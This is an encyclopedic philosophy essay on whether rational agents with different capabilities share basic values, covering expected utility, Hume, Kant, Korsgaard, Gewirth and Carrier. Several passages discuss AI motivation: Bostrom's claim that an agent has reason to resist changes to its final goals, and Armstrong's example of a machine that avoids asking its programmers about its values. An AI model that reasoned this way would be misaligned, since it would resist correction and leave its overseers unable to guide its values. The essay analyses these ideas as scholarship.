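# Whether all rational agents share the same first values when their capabilities differ

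## The question, and the difference between a value and a goal

Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything that every rational agent has reason to care about, whatever else it wants. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but possibly a state, a firm or a machine. Some philosophers hold that being rational is enough to commit an agent to certain values, of which the moral law is the best-known candidate. Others hold that reason only helps agents get what they already want. Agents also differ in what they can bring about, so a powerful agent may be able to act on a value when a weak one cannot. Whether the two can still share their most basic values depends partly on how a value differs from a goal.

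Suppose two agents care about the same region, where a disease is common. Each puts a value of 100 on the region being free of the disease, 10 on the region having a village clinic, and 0 on nothing changing. Each has the means for only one project. Either agent could build the clinic for certain, or run a campaign to eradicate the disease, which would either succeed or change nothing. The campaign would succeed with probability 0.6 if the strong agent ran it and 0.01 if the weak agent did.

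The standard way to compare such projects is by *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes expected utility theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

| Option | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication campaign | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 |
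| Village clinic | 10 | 10 |

So the strong agent should try to eradicate the disease and the weak one should build the clinic. They have different goals even though they have the same values and follow the same rule. The campaign is the better project only if its probability of success is above 0.1, since 100 times that probability must exceed 10.

A *value* is what an agent ranks outcomes by, whether or not it can bring any of them about. A *goal*, or end, is an outcome that an agent has decided to bring about and plans for. An *option* is something an agent can choose to do in a given situation, and *capability* is what an agent can bring about with its abilities, resources, knowledge and position. In the example, capability affects the probabilities. It can also affect which options an agent has, since an agent too poor to start a campaign can only consider the clinic.

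The weak agent still prefers a region without the disease to anything else on the list, but this preference does not affect its decision. If it valued eradication at 500 instead of 100, the campaign would come to 5 and the clinic would still be the better option. It would have reason to act differently only if it valued eradication at more than 1,000. An *actionable value* is one that affects which of an agent's options is best. Freedom from the disease is not an actionable value for the weak agent, but it is for the strong agent, which would build the clinic if it did not care about eradication.

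The threshold of 0.1 depends only on the agent's values. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring how much an agent values something by the gamble it would accept in exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this method with three holiday destinations. Here, a value of 10 for the clinic on a scale from 0 to 100 means that the agent is indifferent between having the clinic for certain and a lottery with a 0.1 chance of a disease-free region and a 0.9 chance of nothing. The agent's capability determines only whether its campaign's chance of success is above or below that threshold.

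This also determines what it means for two agents to have the same values. They must agree on the order of the outcomes and the relative distances between them, but not on the particular numbers. If we double every number and add 7, the outcomes stand at 7, 27 and 207, and the threshold is still (27 − 7)/(207 − 7) = 0.1. If we instead move the clinic from 10 to 70, the order stays the same, but the strong agent's 60 now falls short and both agents should build. The agents need not care equally strongly about the outcomes. Two people can have identical preferences over the three holidays, including lotteries over them, even if one would love the best holiday and the other thinks it only the least bad. Utilities measured in this way don't let us compare how strong the two people's preferences are, and the example doesn't require that comparison.

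Expected utility theory leaves open whether to use an agent's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. These differ when an agent misjudges itself. A weak agent that believes its chance of success is 0.6 should, given that belief, start the campaign, even though it will almost certainly fail. This is one reason to count knowledge, including knowledge of one's own powers, as part of capability.

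### Wish and choice

The distinction is at least as old as Aristotle, who separates wishing from choosing in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, and for things their own efforts could never affect, such as a particular athlete's victory. But they choose only what they think they could bring about themselves, and anyone who claimed to have chosen the impossible would seem silly. Aristotle adds that we wish more for the goal and choose what leads to it. For example, we wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make us healthy. His "goal" is closer to a value in the sense above, since a person can wish for it without planning anything.

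Aristotle puts the same limit on deliberation. No Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, and a person who needs money and finds no way to get it gives up the search. Each group deliberates about what its own efforts can do. But Aristotle counts what friends can do as in a sense within one's own power, and this matters for the weak agent. Suppose the strong agent is already running its campaign, and the weak one can join instead of building its clinic. The clinic would add 10 whatever happened to the disease. If joining raises the campaign's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, it adds 20, so the weak agent should join. Its decision now depends on the value that previously made no difference to it.

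Aristotle's distinction between the possible and the impossible doesn't quite fit the example. The weak agent has a one in a hundred chance of eradicating the disease, but it chooses the clinic because that is a better use of its means. If the clinic were worth only half a point, the campaign would be worth attempting at the same odds.

Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between wanting and intending. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that few of them would say people intend to win a lottery when they put their chance at about one in a million, however strongly they want to win. Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise what people do over time and with one another. This is why the definition of a goal includes planning. Someone can coherently want an expensive car for years without intending to take the kind of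 job that would pay for it.

Ordinary speakers seem to distinguish values from goals too. For *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) collected nearly 400 uses of six verbs from a news database. Two coders, who could not see which verb the writer had used, rated how controllable the thing wanted or intended was, from −2 to +2. The averages were between −0.28 and 0.24 for "want", "wish" and "hope", and between 0.94 and 1.46 for "intend", "plan" and "decide". On their account of the everyday concept, a person who wants to do something must ask whether she is capable of it, and whether she has other desires that outweigh it, before the desire becomes an intention. These findings suggest that the difference between a value and a goal is more than a philosopher's stipulation, though evidence about verbs cannot settle which goals are rational.

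### Three claims of universality

A *first value* is a value that a rational agent would supposedly have reason to hold before its other values, or regardless of what those are. This is a working term, not an established one, and there may not be any first values. People who say that all rational agents have something in common may mean one of three things, and capability affects each differently.

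They may mean that all rational agents share some value. The clinic example is consistent with this claim, because the two agents keep their values while their goals diverge. Capability could undermine the claim in other ways. If a value can never affect what an agent does, it is hard to say what reason the agent has to hold it. Nick Bostrom raises another problem in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents. Storing or processing part of an agent's utility function may take a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference, which gives the agent an instrumental reason to discard that part. The weak agent's concern with eradication would be an obvious candidate for removal. The argument applies most directly to software, because people can hardly delete a value so neatly.

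A more modest claim is that all rational agents have reason to pursue some common means, whatever they value. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a version of this claim. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival, better technology and more resources, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. Something useful in this way is a *convergent instrumental goal*. Bostrom's "final goals" are what an agent ultimately wants, so they are closer to values than to adopted plans. He combines this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. One can therefore deny that intelligent agents must share values and still expect them to pursue many of the same means.

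Gathering tools uses up resources, though, and an agent's capability directly affects whether it is worthwhile. Bostrom acknowledges that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the effort, and that latecomers may find that rivals have already taken what was available. In the clinic example, suppose each agent can train extra staff, which uses up the equivalent of 5 points and multiplies the campaign's chance of success by 1.5. The strong agent's chance rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and its expected score rises from 60 points to 85 after subtracting the 5. The weak agent's chance rises only from 0.01 to 0.015, so it still builds the clinic and the 5 points are wasted.

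The remaining claim is that all rational agents are bound by the same *norms of choice*, whether or not they share values or means. A norm of choice is a rule for getting from values and beliefs to a decision. One candidate is maximising expected utility. Another is Kant's hypothetical imperative, under which whoever wills an end must also will the necessary means in his power. Decision theory, as philosophers usually present it, is an account of such norms, since it sets aside which desires are appropriate.

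Rich and poor people can seem to follow different norms when they follow the same ones. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket returns 10,000 ducats on average, but each further ducat is worth less to a person the more he has, so the possible loss matters far more to the pauper. Both men may be maximising expected utility, and may even agree on what any given level of wealth is worth, but choose differently because they start with different amounts.

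Differences in capability could still threaten this claim, because following a norm takes information and effort. Bostrom notes that agents who do not expect to meet a shrewd bookmaker lose little by leaving some of their beliefs incoherent, and may save mental effort. It is an open question whether such an agent breaks a norm that binds it or follows a less demanding norm that suits its circumstances. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on its rivals, lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

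### Whether reason sets ends

Whether there can be first values at all depends on what reason can do. The classic case against them comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739–40). Hume argues that reason discovers truths, including truths about what causes what, but moves people to act only if they already care about the effects. Reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. One can fault it only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means insufficient for the end, and even then the mistake is in the judgement, not the passion. Hume concludes that a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. If Hume is right, reason supplies no first values, and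 learning the limits of one's powers changes only what one wills as a means. People would stop willing an action once they discovered that it would not produce the effect they wanted.

Many philosophers take Hume to have reduced practical reason to instrumental rationality, which is choosing suitable means to the ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) doubts that he held even that much, since, strictly speaking, he found fault only with beliefs and never with intentions or actions. The opposing view is that some ends are worth pursuing whatever anyone desires. A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows which button will start it, is coherent when he decides to press it, but on this view he has no reason to. Kant's version of the argument, in the *Groundwork* (1785), is that ends people adopt at pleasure have only relative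 worth, whereas rational beings exist as ends in themselves. Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who therefore prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even if the man plans flawlessly. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), argues against the Humean position that unless some principles direct people to adopt certain ends, nothing can require them to take the means to the ends they have. If she is right, nobody can give up shared values and keep only a shared norm of taking the means to one's ends, because that norm depends on principles about which ends to adopt.

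## Arguments that every rational agent must start from certain values

Several writers have tried to identify the ends that reason sets, if it sets any. One argument starts from the wish to know what is worth valuing, another from uncertainty about one's own goals, and another from what anyone needs in order to act at all. If any of these arguments works, its conclusion holds for every rational agent, including agents that can do very little.

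Weakness can cause trouble for such an argument in two ways. A premise may be false of a weak agent, so the agent has no reason to accept the conclusion. Or the premises and conclusion may all be true of the weak agent, but it has no opportunity to act on the value. A castaway alone on an island may have a duty not to steal, and may even care about it, although there is nobody to steal from. Only a false premise threatens the claim that all rational agents share the value. The castaway still has the value without being able to act on it, as does the weak agent that cares about eradicating the disease.

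### Wanting to know what is worth valuing

Richard Carrier, a historian who also writes on philosophy, asks what a mind with no desires would do. His answer is that it would do nothing, and would not even wonder whether it ought to want something. He then imagines giving a perfectly rational computer a single value, that of knowing whether anything is worth valuing, and argues that it could work out the rest:

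1. The computer can stay inert or look for an answer. If it stays inert, it will never find anything worth pursuing.
2. If it looks, then in the absence of other information there is an even chance that something is worth pursuing.
3. If something is worth pursuing, a rational mind would want to pursue it. So the computer should want to look, and its starting value was the right one to give it.
4. A search is more likely to succeed with true beliefs and sound reasoning. So the computer should also value knowledge and rationality.
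5. The computer can compare a future self that finds life satisfying with one that finds satisfaction in nothing. The first would refuse to change places, and the second, once informed, would agree to. So the computer should value *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for a life that goes well, which Carrier understands as satisfaction with life.

Carrier then derives the values of companionship, compassion and moral conduct from similar comparisons. For example, the computer could share other minds' pleasures in a world with company and still arrange time alone, but in a solitary world it could only be alone.

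The starting value does not come from reason alone. When a reader suggested that a machine with no values would logically have to adopt it, Carrier replied that somebody would still have to assign it, since otherwise the machine would never work anything out. He claims only that the machine would then agree its makers had been right. The first three steps therefore do not apply to an agent that wants other things and has no curiosity about what is worth wanting. Carrier can still say that such an agent needs knowledge and sound reasoning to get what it wants, but that makes them common means, not first values.

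The argument depends little on the even odds in step 2. Any chance above zero would be enough if looking had no downside, and the figure depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if "nothing is worth pursuing", "one thing is" and "several things are" were equally likely, the chance of finding something would be two in three.

Lance Bush, then a graduate student in social psychology, made the most probing objection in a comment on Carrier's essay. He argued that a universe with valuers contains more valuing than an empty one but is not therefore more valuable, because things can only be valuable to someone. If trillions of beings valued staring at walls, their universe would still be worth nothing to him. He added that an ignorant mind might give even odds that square circles exist, and would be wrong.

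Carrier replied that his argument doesn't need values that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. The computer asks only which attitudes would lead to outcomes it would find desirable once it had those attitudes. A future self with desires can give reasons for having them, and a future self without desires would have no reason to object.

This answers the complaint about objective value but leaves a gap at step 5. The computer wants to know an answer, but it could learn that a future self would be glad to have acquired desires and still not care whether that self ever existed. Carrier also says in one passage that the inert self would ask to change places once it understood the alternative, and in another that it has no preference. If it asks to change places, it already wants something. If it has no preference, the comparison gives the computer no reason to choose either future unless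 the computer already prefers satisfied selves to inert ones, and that preference would be a second starting value.

The argument also depends on what the computer can do. If it cannot search, it has no choice to make at step 1. If it can search but cannot act on what it finds, it can still pursue its starting value, knowledge, but a satisfying life may be out of reach. Carrier accepts such limits. He says that enjoying valued things is worthwhile only if the effort stays below some threshold. He also holds that any world with valuers is more valuable than a world without them, unless nobody in it can achieve anything they value.

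### What finding out is worth

Carrier's computer never has to give up anything to inquire. Decision theorists have studied when inquiry is worthwhile for agents that want knowledge only for its uses. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, trace the central result to I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that free information, meaning information the agent gives up nothing to get, cannot lower the agent's expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the relevant states of the world, a condition that can fail in games between several players.

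The proof is short. Let *a* stand for an option, *s* for a state of the world, *e* for a possible finding, *p* for probability and *u* for value. The best the agent can do without the information is

max over *a* of Σₛ p(s) u(a, s),

and with the information it can expect

Σₑ p(e) × [max over *a* of Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)].

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because an agent can ignore what it finds, choose the same option regardless, and do exactly as well as before. It may do better by letting its choice depend on what it finds.

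The gain depends on what the agent can do. Suppose that before each agent in the clinic example commits its resources, a survey would show it whether its own campaign would succeed. An agent would build the clinic if it learned that its campaign would fail.

| Expected utility | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | 60 | 10 |
| Free survey | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 | 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 |
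| Survey costing 2 points | 62 | 8.9 |

If taking the survey loses no points, both agents should take it, as Good's theorem implies. If it loses 2 points, the strong agent should still take it and the weak agent should not. A less reliable survey could be worthless to the weak agent even if taking it lost no points. If the most favorable result raised the agent's chance of success from 0.01 to only 0.09, the campaign's expected value would be 9 points, and the agent would build the clinic whatever the result. An agent with only one option can never gain from information in this way, because it has no other option to switch to.

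Bostrom argues that information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to that agent, assuming the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and other agents cannot see into its mind. He gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that benefits from knowing less. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then, with little left to decide, digests part of its own brain. So an agent that wants knowledge only as a means may have no reason to accept even steps 1 to 4 of Carrier's argument if thinking uses resources.

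Good's theorem concerns facts about the world, whereas Carrier's computer is trying to learn what to value. London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for learning what to value. They treat reflection on one's values as a way of splitting an option into more specific versions. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and each at first thinks that dividing it would be no better than fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. "Divide the orange" now has two versions, one better for both of them and one worse for both.

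The theorem assumes that the agent is uncertain how reflection will turn out, and that its present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it expects to have afterwards. London and Mohseni prove that such an agent always gains in expectation from reflecting on one of its best options. For example, if the option is worth 10 and reflection splits it into two equally likely versions worth 14 and 6, the agent can choose the version worth 14, whereas before reflecting it would have had to accept the average.

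But the agent gains those 4 points only if it can choose between the versions. If it can tell them apart but cannot control which one happens, its option is still worth 10. London and Mohseni's model allows for this, since an agent may draw finer distinctions than it can act on. Their formula also leaves out the time and effort that reflection takes. The theorem therefore doesn't support a universal duty to examine one's values. An agent that had already decided how much it values every possible act would gain nothing from reflecting further, and neither would an agent with no control over the details of what it does.

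An agent's capabilities can even make it avoid learning about its own values when it could simply ask. Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes a machine that is undecided between valuing only cakes and valuing only deaths, and gives each an even chance of being correct. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that its programmers, if asked, will tell it that cake is the right value. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it does not ask, it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If the same machine, with the same uncertainty about its values, could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would score 3 by asking and 1.5 by not asking, so it would prefer to ask.

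This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the programmers' answer changes the standard by which the machine scores its actions. The machine knows that asking would make it value only cake, but its values stay evenly split as long as it does not ask. London and Mohseni assume that such predictable shifts do not occur. Armstrong proposes a similar requirement for machines that learn values, that none of the machine's actions may change how likely it expects to find each value correct. He shows that this must hold conditional on every fact, because otherwise a machine that does not yet know which option is hard for it would still avoid hearing that the hard option is the moral one.

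### Keeping the most freedom to change course

An agent that does not know what to value might at least avoid committing itself. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, an online forum discussion, contains an argument of this kind in the form of a parable. People must choose among five alternatives. A Christian and a Muslim each recommend one without giving reasons, a humanist appeals to well-being and progress, an existentialist tells everyone to decide individually, and a nihilist suggests drawing lots. Then a man in the crowd argues as follows:

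1. We do not know which alternative is best.
2. We may find out in the future.
3. So the better alternative is the one that leaves the most freedom to change the decision later.

The forum's original poster offers this as a definition of rationality and as a reason to doubt that intelligence is compatible with every goal. On this view, values exist independently of the agent, who can prepare to discover them without knowing what they are.

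The replies mostly concern another of the poster's examples. A superintelligent agent wants to make cups for their own sake, and it knows that on New Year's Eve this terminal goal will change to making paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. The poster thinks that an intelligent agent would start it now. One respondent said that a utility function that changes over time is irrational by the usual axioms, and that an agent with a consistent preference for cups before the date and paperclips after it could simply calculate what to do. Another described such an agent as having one unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". A third said that making paperclips early would be better from the future agent's perspective, but that this is irrelevant to the present agent, which is indifferent to paperclips.

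The poster answered that an agent that ignores a possible change in its goals is not really intelligent, and that an agent that allows for the change is not really following its present goal. This answer treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. An agent may be unsure what it values now, in which case a later discovery would help it do better by its own standards. Or it may expect its present values to be replaced by different ones. Bostrom argues that an agent in this second position usually has reason to resist the change, since it is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them. It would still benefit from being free to change the means it uses to pursue those goals.

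The parable's conclusion is too strong even for an agent of the first kind. Ten extra options that the agent would never take give it more freedom but nothing it values. Keeping options open also means giving up other things, and an agent that keeps every option open forever achieves nothing. Premises 1 and 2 support the weaker rule that an agent should keep an option open when the chance of needing it, multiplied by its value if needed, exceeds the value of what the agent gives up to keep it.

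This rule depends on the agent's capability. Suppose an agent knows that one of two projects is worth 100 points to it and the other is worth nothing. It thinks each is equally likely to be the valuable one, and it will learn which next year. Let *k* be its chance of completing whichever project it chooses. Committing now is worth 50*k*, and waiting is worth 100*k* minus whatever the agent loses through the delay. If it loses 5 points, waiting is better only if *k* is above 0.1. The strong agent, with its chance of 0.6, should wait, but the weak agent, with its chance of 0.01, should commit now.

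The parable's argument does not apply to some weak agents. Premise 2 is false of an agent that cannot inquire or that will die before the answer arrives. An agent with a single option has no alternatives to compare. The agent with the factory is close to this position, since it can decide only when to start. Theorems on power-seeking concern the related idea that open options are useful for most goals, but that usefulness would not make freedom a first value.

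### Freedom and well-being

Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from the fact that people act. It does not assume curiosity or doubt. In outline:

1. Anyone who acts has some purpose and regards it as worth achieving.
2. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving purposes in general. Freedom here means control over one's own behaviour, and well-being includes such basic conditions of action as life and health.
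3. So every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So every agent must claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought not to take them away.
5. An agent makes this claim simply because it is an agent with purposes. Since that is equally true of all other agents, it must grant them the same rights.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, reports the conclusion as the "Principle of Generic Consistency", under which all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. He cites the argument because A. Kornai used it as a starting point for work on the morality of artificial intelligence.

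Critics most often reject the step from 3 to 4. An agent can need something and fight to keep it without thinking that others have a duty to leave it alone, as two people dying of thirst might fight over a single bottle of water. Gewirth replies that an agent who denies having the right must accept that others may take what it cannot do without, and so contradicts itself. But "may" can mean only that no duty forbids others to take the water, and an amoral agent can accept this while still being determined to stop them. It contradicts itself only if it also holds that they ought to leave the water alone, and whether it must hold this is the point in dispute. Once an agent has claimed the right because it has purposes, denying the same right to others is much harder.

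Weakness does not make the premises false. Even someone confined to bed has purposes, and needs some control and some health to achieve them. Freedom and well-being would not be enough to achieve an impossible purpose, but premise 2 requires only that they be necessary. If the argument worked, it would work for any agent that acts. Capability affects how much an agent must do to comply with the conclusion. An agent that cannot affect anyone respects everyone's rights without effort, but strong agents may have to do a good deal to respect its rights. David Gauthier's account, which bases morality on bargains for mutual advantage, gives less protection to those with little to offer.

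Michael Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture from 2018, reaches a similar conclusion without the disputed claim of a right:

1. A rational agent has the capacity to know what the world is like and to satisfy its desires.
2. An ideal agent has and uses these capacities as robustly as possible, whatever its desires are and whatever the world is like.
3. Some desires would get in the way. An agent that wanted to believe that grass is red could not both satisfy this desire and know the colour of grass.
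4. So an ideal agent must have a dominant desire not to interfere with its own capacities, now or later, and to do what it can to develop and maintain them.
5. Other agents stand to it much as its own later selves do. So it must also want to help them and not to interfere with them.

The last step is doubtful. An agent's later self depends on what the agent does now, so an ideal agent would have to care about its future. But an agent's capacities depend on how others treat it, and its caring about them does not by itself make those capacities more secure. To fill this gap, Smith supposes that the ideal agent's companions are also ideal and would therefore help it. That describes a community in which everyone is better off for caring, but it does not show that an agent is irrational if it is indifferent to less ideal companions.

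Smith's standard of rationality also includes capability, since his ideal agent has the relevant capacities to the highest possible degree. Weakness alone therefore makes an agent fall short of the ideal. But step 4 requires ideal agents only to do what they can, and an agent who can help nobody meets such a requirement by doing nothing.

Smith explains separately when a lack of ability removes a moral requirement. A shark that attacks a swimmer breaks no moral prohibition, because it cannot understand that it is harming anyone. A young child may understand this much, and so be subject to the prohibition, but has an excuse if they cannot yet understand that harming people is wrong. Normal adults have no such excuse. For Smith, then, whether the requirement applies to an agent depends on the agent's understanding, and whether we can hold the agent responsible for breaking it depends on further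 capacities. An adult who understands the requirement but has no means of harming or helping anyone is still subject to it.

### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard looks for shared commitments in the nature of agency. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People cannot avoid acting, since even deciding to do nothing is a way of acting.
2. To act is already to be subject to two principles: take the necessary means to your ends, and act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow.
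3. So both principles bind every agent, whatever it happens to want.

The second principle is Kant's categorical imperative, from which Korsgaard derives a commitment to valuing humanity. In theories of this type, which philosophers call *constitutivist*, a norm binds agents because of its role in making them agents. Olof Leffler's *Rationality, Shmationality* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2024) reviews the debate over these theories.

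The best-known objection comes from David Enoch, who imagines *shmagents*, beings very like agents but without the commitments that supposedly come with agency. A chess player has to follow the rules and try to win, but nobody has to play chess. Enoch similarly asks why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent. Some constitutivists answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable, because anyone who tries to give it up is still acting. Others answer that agency is valuable, and that this justifies following its norms.

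Leffler has a newer objection to each answer. The claim that agents cannot give up agency does not cover beings that never had it. He imagines a Martian that is moved by beliefs and desires but has no commitment to Korsgaard's principles. It could be intelligent, well informed and able to reflect on what it does. One would expect moral and rational norms to apply to it, but Korsgaard's theory cannot explain why they would. Like us, the Martian may have to keep making choices, but the standards those choices must meet depend on its own constitution.

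The appeal to value has a different problem: the value meant to justify agency can support a form of shmagency equally well, or better. Suppose that following the categorical imperative is valuable because it makes people happy. Following the golden rule might make them just as happy. Leffler also imagines a murderer who comes to the door every Tuesday asking for a friend who is hiding inside. If the categorical imperative forbids lying, people would be happier following it every day except Tuesday. A constitutivist therefore needs to show that the value supports agency more than its close alternatives, not only that agency has some value.

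Leffler himself argues against constitutivism about *structural rationality*, the coherence among an agent's beliefs and intentions, which includes taking the necessary means to one's ends. If his objections succeed, they also undermine one argument for the view that rational agents share norms of choice even if they share no values. The norms might still be universal, but something other than the nature of agency would have to explain why.

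Shmagents need not be weak, and Leffler's Martian is highly capable, but the problem is easier to see in simple agents. If acting requires a commitment to principles for everyone, then animals and infants do not act in the required sense, and premise 2 is false of much of what they do. Korsgaard can keep her conclusion true of all agents by excluding them, but it then holds only for beings with fairly sophisticated minds, and few people would be surprised that such beings have something in common. The theory still applies fully to a person with a sophisticated mind but no means, though she may have few occasions to act on it.

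### Practical reason in a particular body

Sharon Street shares Korsgaard's view that things are valuable only from the point of view of creatures who value them, but she denies that this point of view has any universal content. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) sets out their dispute. For Street, an agent's reasons depend on its "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". She accepts that valuing has a logic, so an agent that thinks it has conclusive reason to do something must also see reason to take the necessary means. But on her view, someone who can coherently remain indifferent to the suffering of others has no reason to relieve it.

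Walden has doubts about both sides. He argues that even if Korsgaard has shown that everyone must value humanity, it is far from clear what this requires in a particular case, such as whether to leave a note after denting someone's car. Street's minimal logic also leaves too much open. Walden imagines Igor, who lives in an honour culture and has just been insulted. Igor seems to have a reason to challenge the offender to a duel. Street's standards give him a reason to take necessary means, but a challenge is not strictly necessary for keeping his honour, since he might instead persuade his whole community that duelling is wrong. The standards therefore do not give him the reason he seems to have.

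Walden's solution is that reasons also depend on features of an agent that are neither universal nor values. One is a set of internalised social norms, which excludes some options from consideration. Another is the agent's body. Igor reaches for his tea with his arm because he cannot lift the cup with his mind. For beings like us, Walden argues, the problem of how to drink tea is the problem of how to move one's body so as to drink it. Someone who wants tea does not consider every logically possible way of drinking it and then rule out teleportation. Walden therefore resists treating Igor's bodily limits as just another fact for Igor to take into account, like the location of a café.

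If Walden is right, an agent's capabilities help determine what reasons it has, so two agents with the same values but different bodies face different practical problems from the start. His examples support this as a description of how people deliberate, but they give weaker support to the claim that what an agent can do changes what is worth valuing. Igor and a telekinetic being could value the same cup of tea equally but have reasons to get it in different ways, which is compatible with the distinction between values and options. Walden's proposal does not establish moral universality either, since he accepts that people who have absorbed a moral outlook may still lack decisive reason to follow it, and that a professional burglar can train himself out of it.

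### Intelligence without shared values

Carrier's computer and the agent in the parable both use intelligence to reach values they did not begin with. The orthogonality thesis directly challenges this. Bostrom compares it with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but he does not rely on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

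Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He leaves open whether being fully rational requires more than this. An agent could therefore be extremely intelligent in his sense and still lack whatever further faculty leads people to recognise rights or moral laws. So his thesis does not refute Gewirth or Korsgaard, who make claims about rationality, but it does rule out inferring that an agent must have certain values because it is very capable. Carrier's argument is more vulnerable to the thesis, since its later steps use little besides accurate prediction and valid reasoning.

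Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals. Anyone who denies this for some goal must hold that no efficient agent with that goal could exist, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to design one would fail. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, especially given the range of things people have wanted, from sainthood to serial murder. The simplest kind of artificial agent maximizes whatever utility function its designers give it, and they could replace that function without changing the agent's ability to plan. Carrier might reply that a fully rational machine would then examine the new function and reject it, but a machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi has no motive to ask whether they are worth calculating, unless asking would help it calculate more.

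Carrier and Armstrong agree that a mind must start with some value. Armstrong points out that a machine designed to learn its values cannot begin without any, because it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. It follows only that every mind that acts must have some value, and different minds can start with different ones. A desire for food would motivate an agent to act just as well as a desire to know what is worth valuing would. An agent's other starting values could also make it unwilling to learn new ones, since most values give it a reason to preserve them.

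The thesis has exceptions, some of which concern limited minds. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take up memory. To count as having them, a system may also need to connect them with its decisions, which takes processing power. Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult each time. He thinks it is easy to combine a goal with low intelligence, because one can always make an agent less efficient. But Bostrom's caveat implies that an agent made too limited could no longer hold a complex goal.

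Low capability can rule out a value altogether. A person with no money can still want a disease to end, but a sufficiently simple mind cannot want every agent to have its rights, or want to know whether anything is worth valuing, because it cannot represent such things. If a first value has to hold for all agents, it must be simple enough for the simplest of them. Smith describes a fish that someone has tricked into swimming somewhere for food that isn't there. The fish has gone wrong by the standard of its own desire for food, because it misrepresented where the food was. That standard applies even though the fish cannot value truth.

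## Whether a goal that cannot be reached can be rational

An agent may understand and value an outcome that it cannot bring about. Whether it can rationally adopt that outcome as a goal depends on what having a goal commits it to. Most discussions of that commitment start from Kant.

### Willing the means

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, holds that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs his actions, the "means that are indispensably necessary to it that are in his control". He thinks this follows from what willing is, because to will an effect is to think of oneself as its cause, and so as doing whatever the effect requires. For example, the sure way to bisect a line is to draw two arcs from its endpoints. Someone who knows this and fully wills to bisect the line also wills to draw the arcs.

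The principle applies to every rational agent, but what it requires depends on the agent's powers. Someone with a compass must draw the arcs, while someone without one may have to buy one first. A prisoner who has no compass and cannot get one has no necessary means in his control, so the principle requires nothing of him. Those who have the means can also escape the requirement, as Kant says, by giving up the aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he must kill a rival to do so. He can satisfy the requirement by intending the murder, giving up power, or revising his belief.

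The words "in his control" cause a problem when an agent has some of the necessary means but not all of them. Ending a disease might require a vaccine, which nobody can make, and a list of infected villages, which even a weak agent could compile. Taken literally, the principle requires the weak agent to compile the list even though it is useless without the vaccine. Kant's explanation of the principle avoids this result. An agent that knows there will be no vaccine cannot think of itself as causing the disease to end, so it can wish for that outcome but cannot will it.

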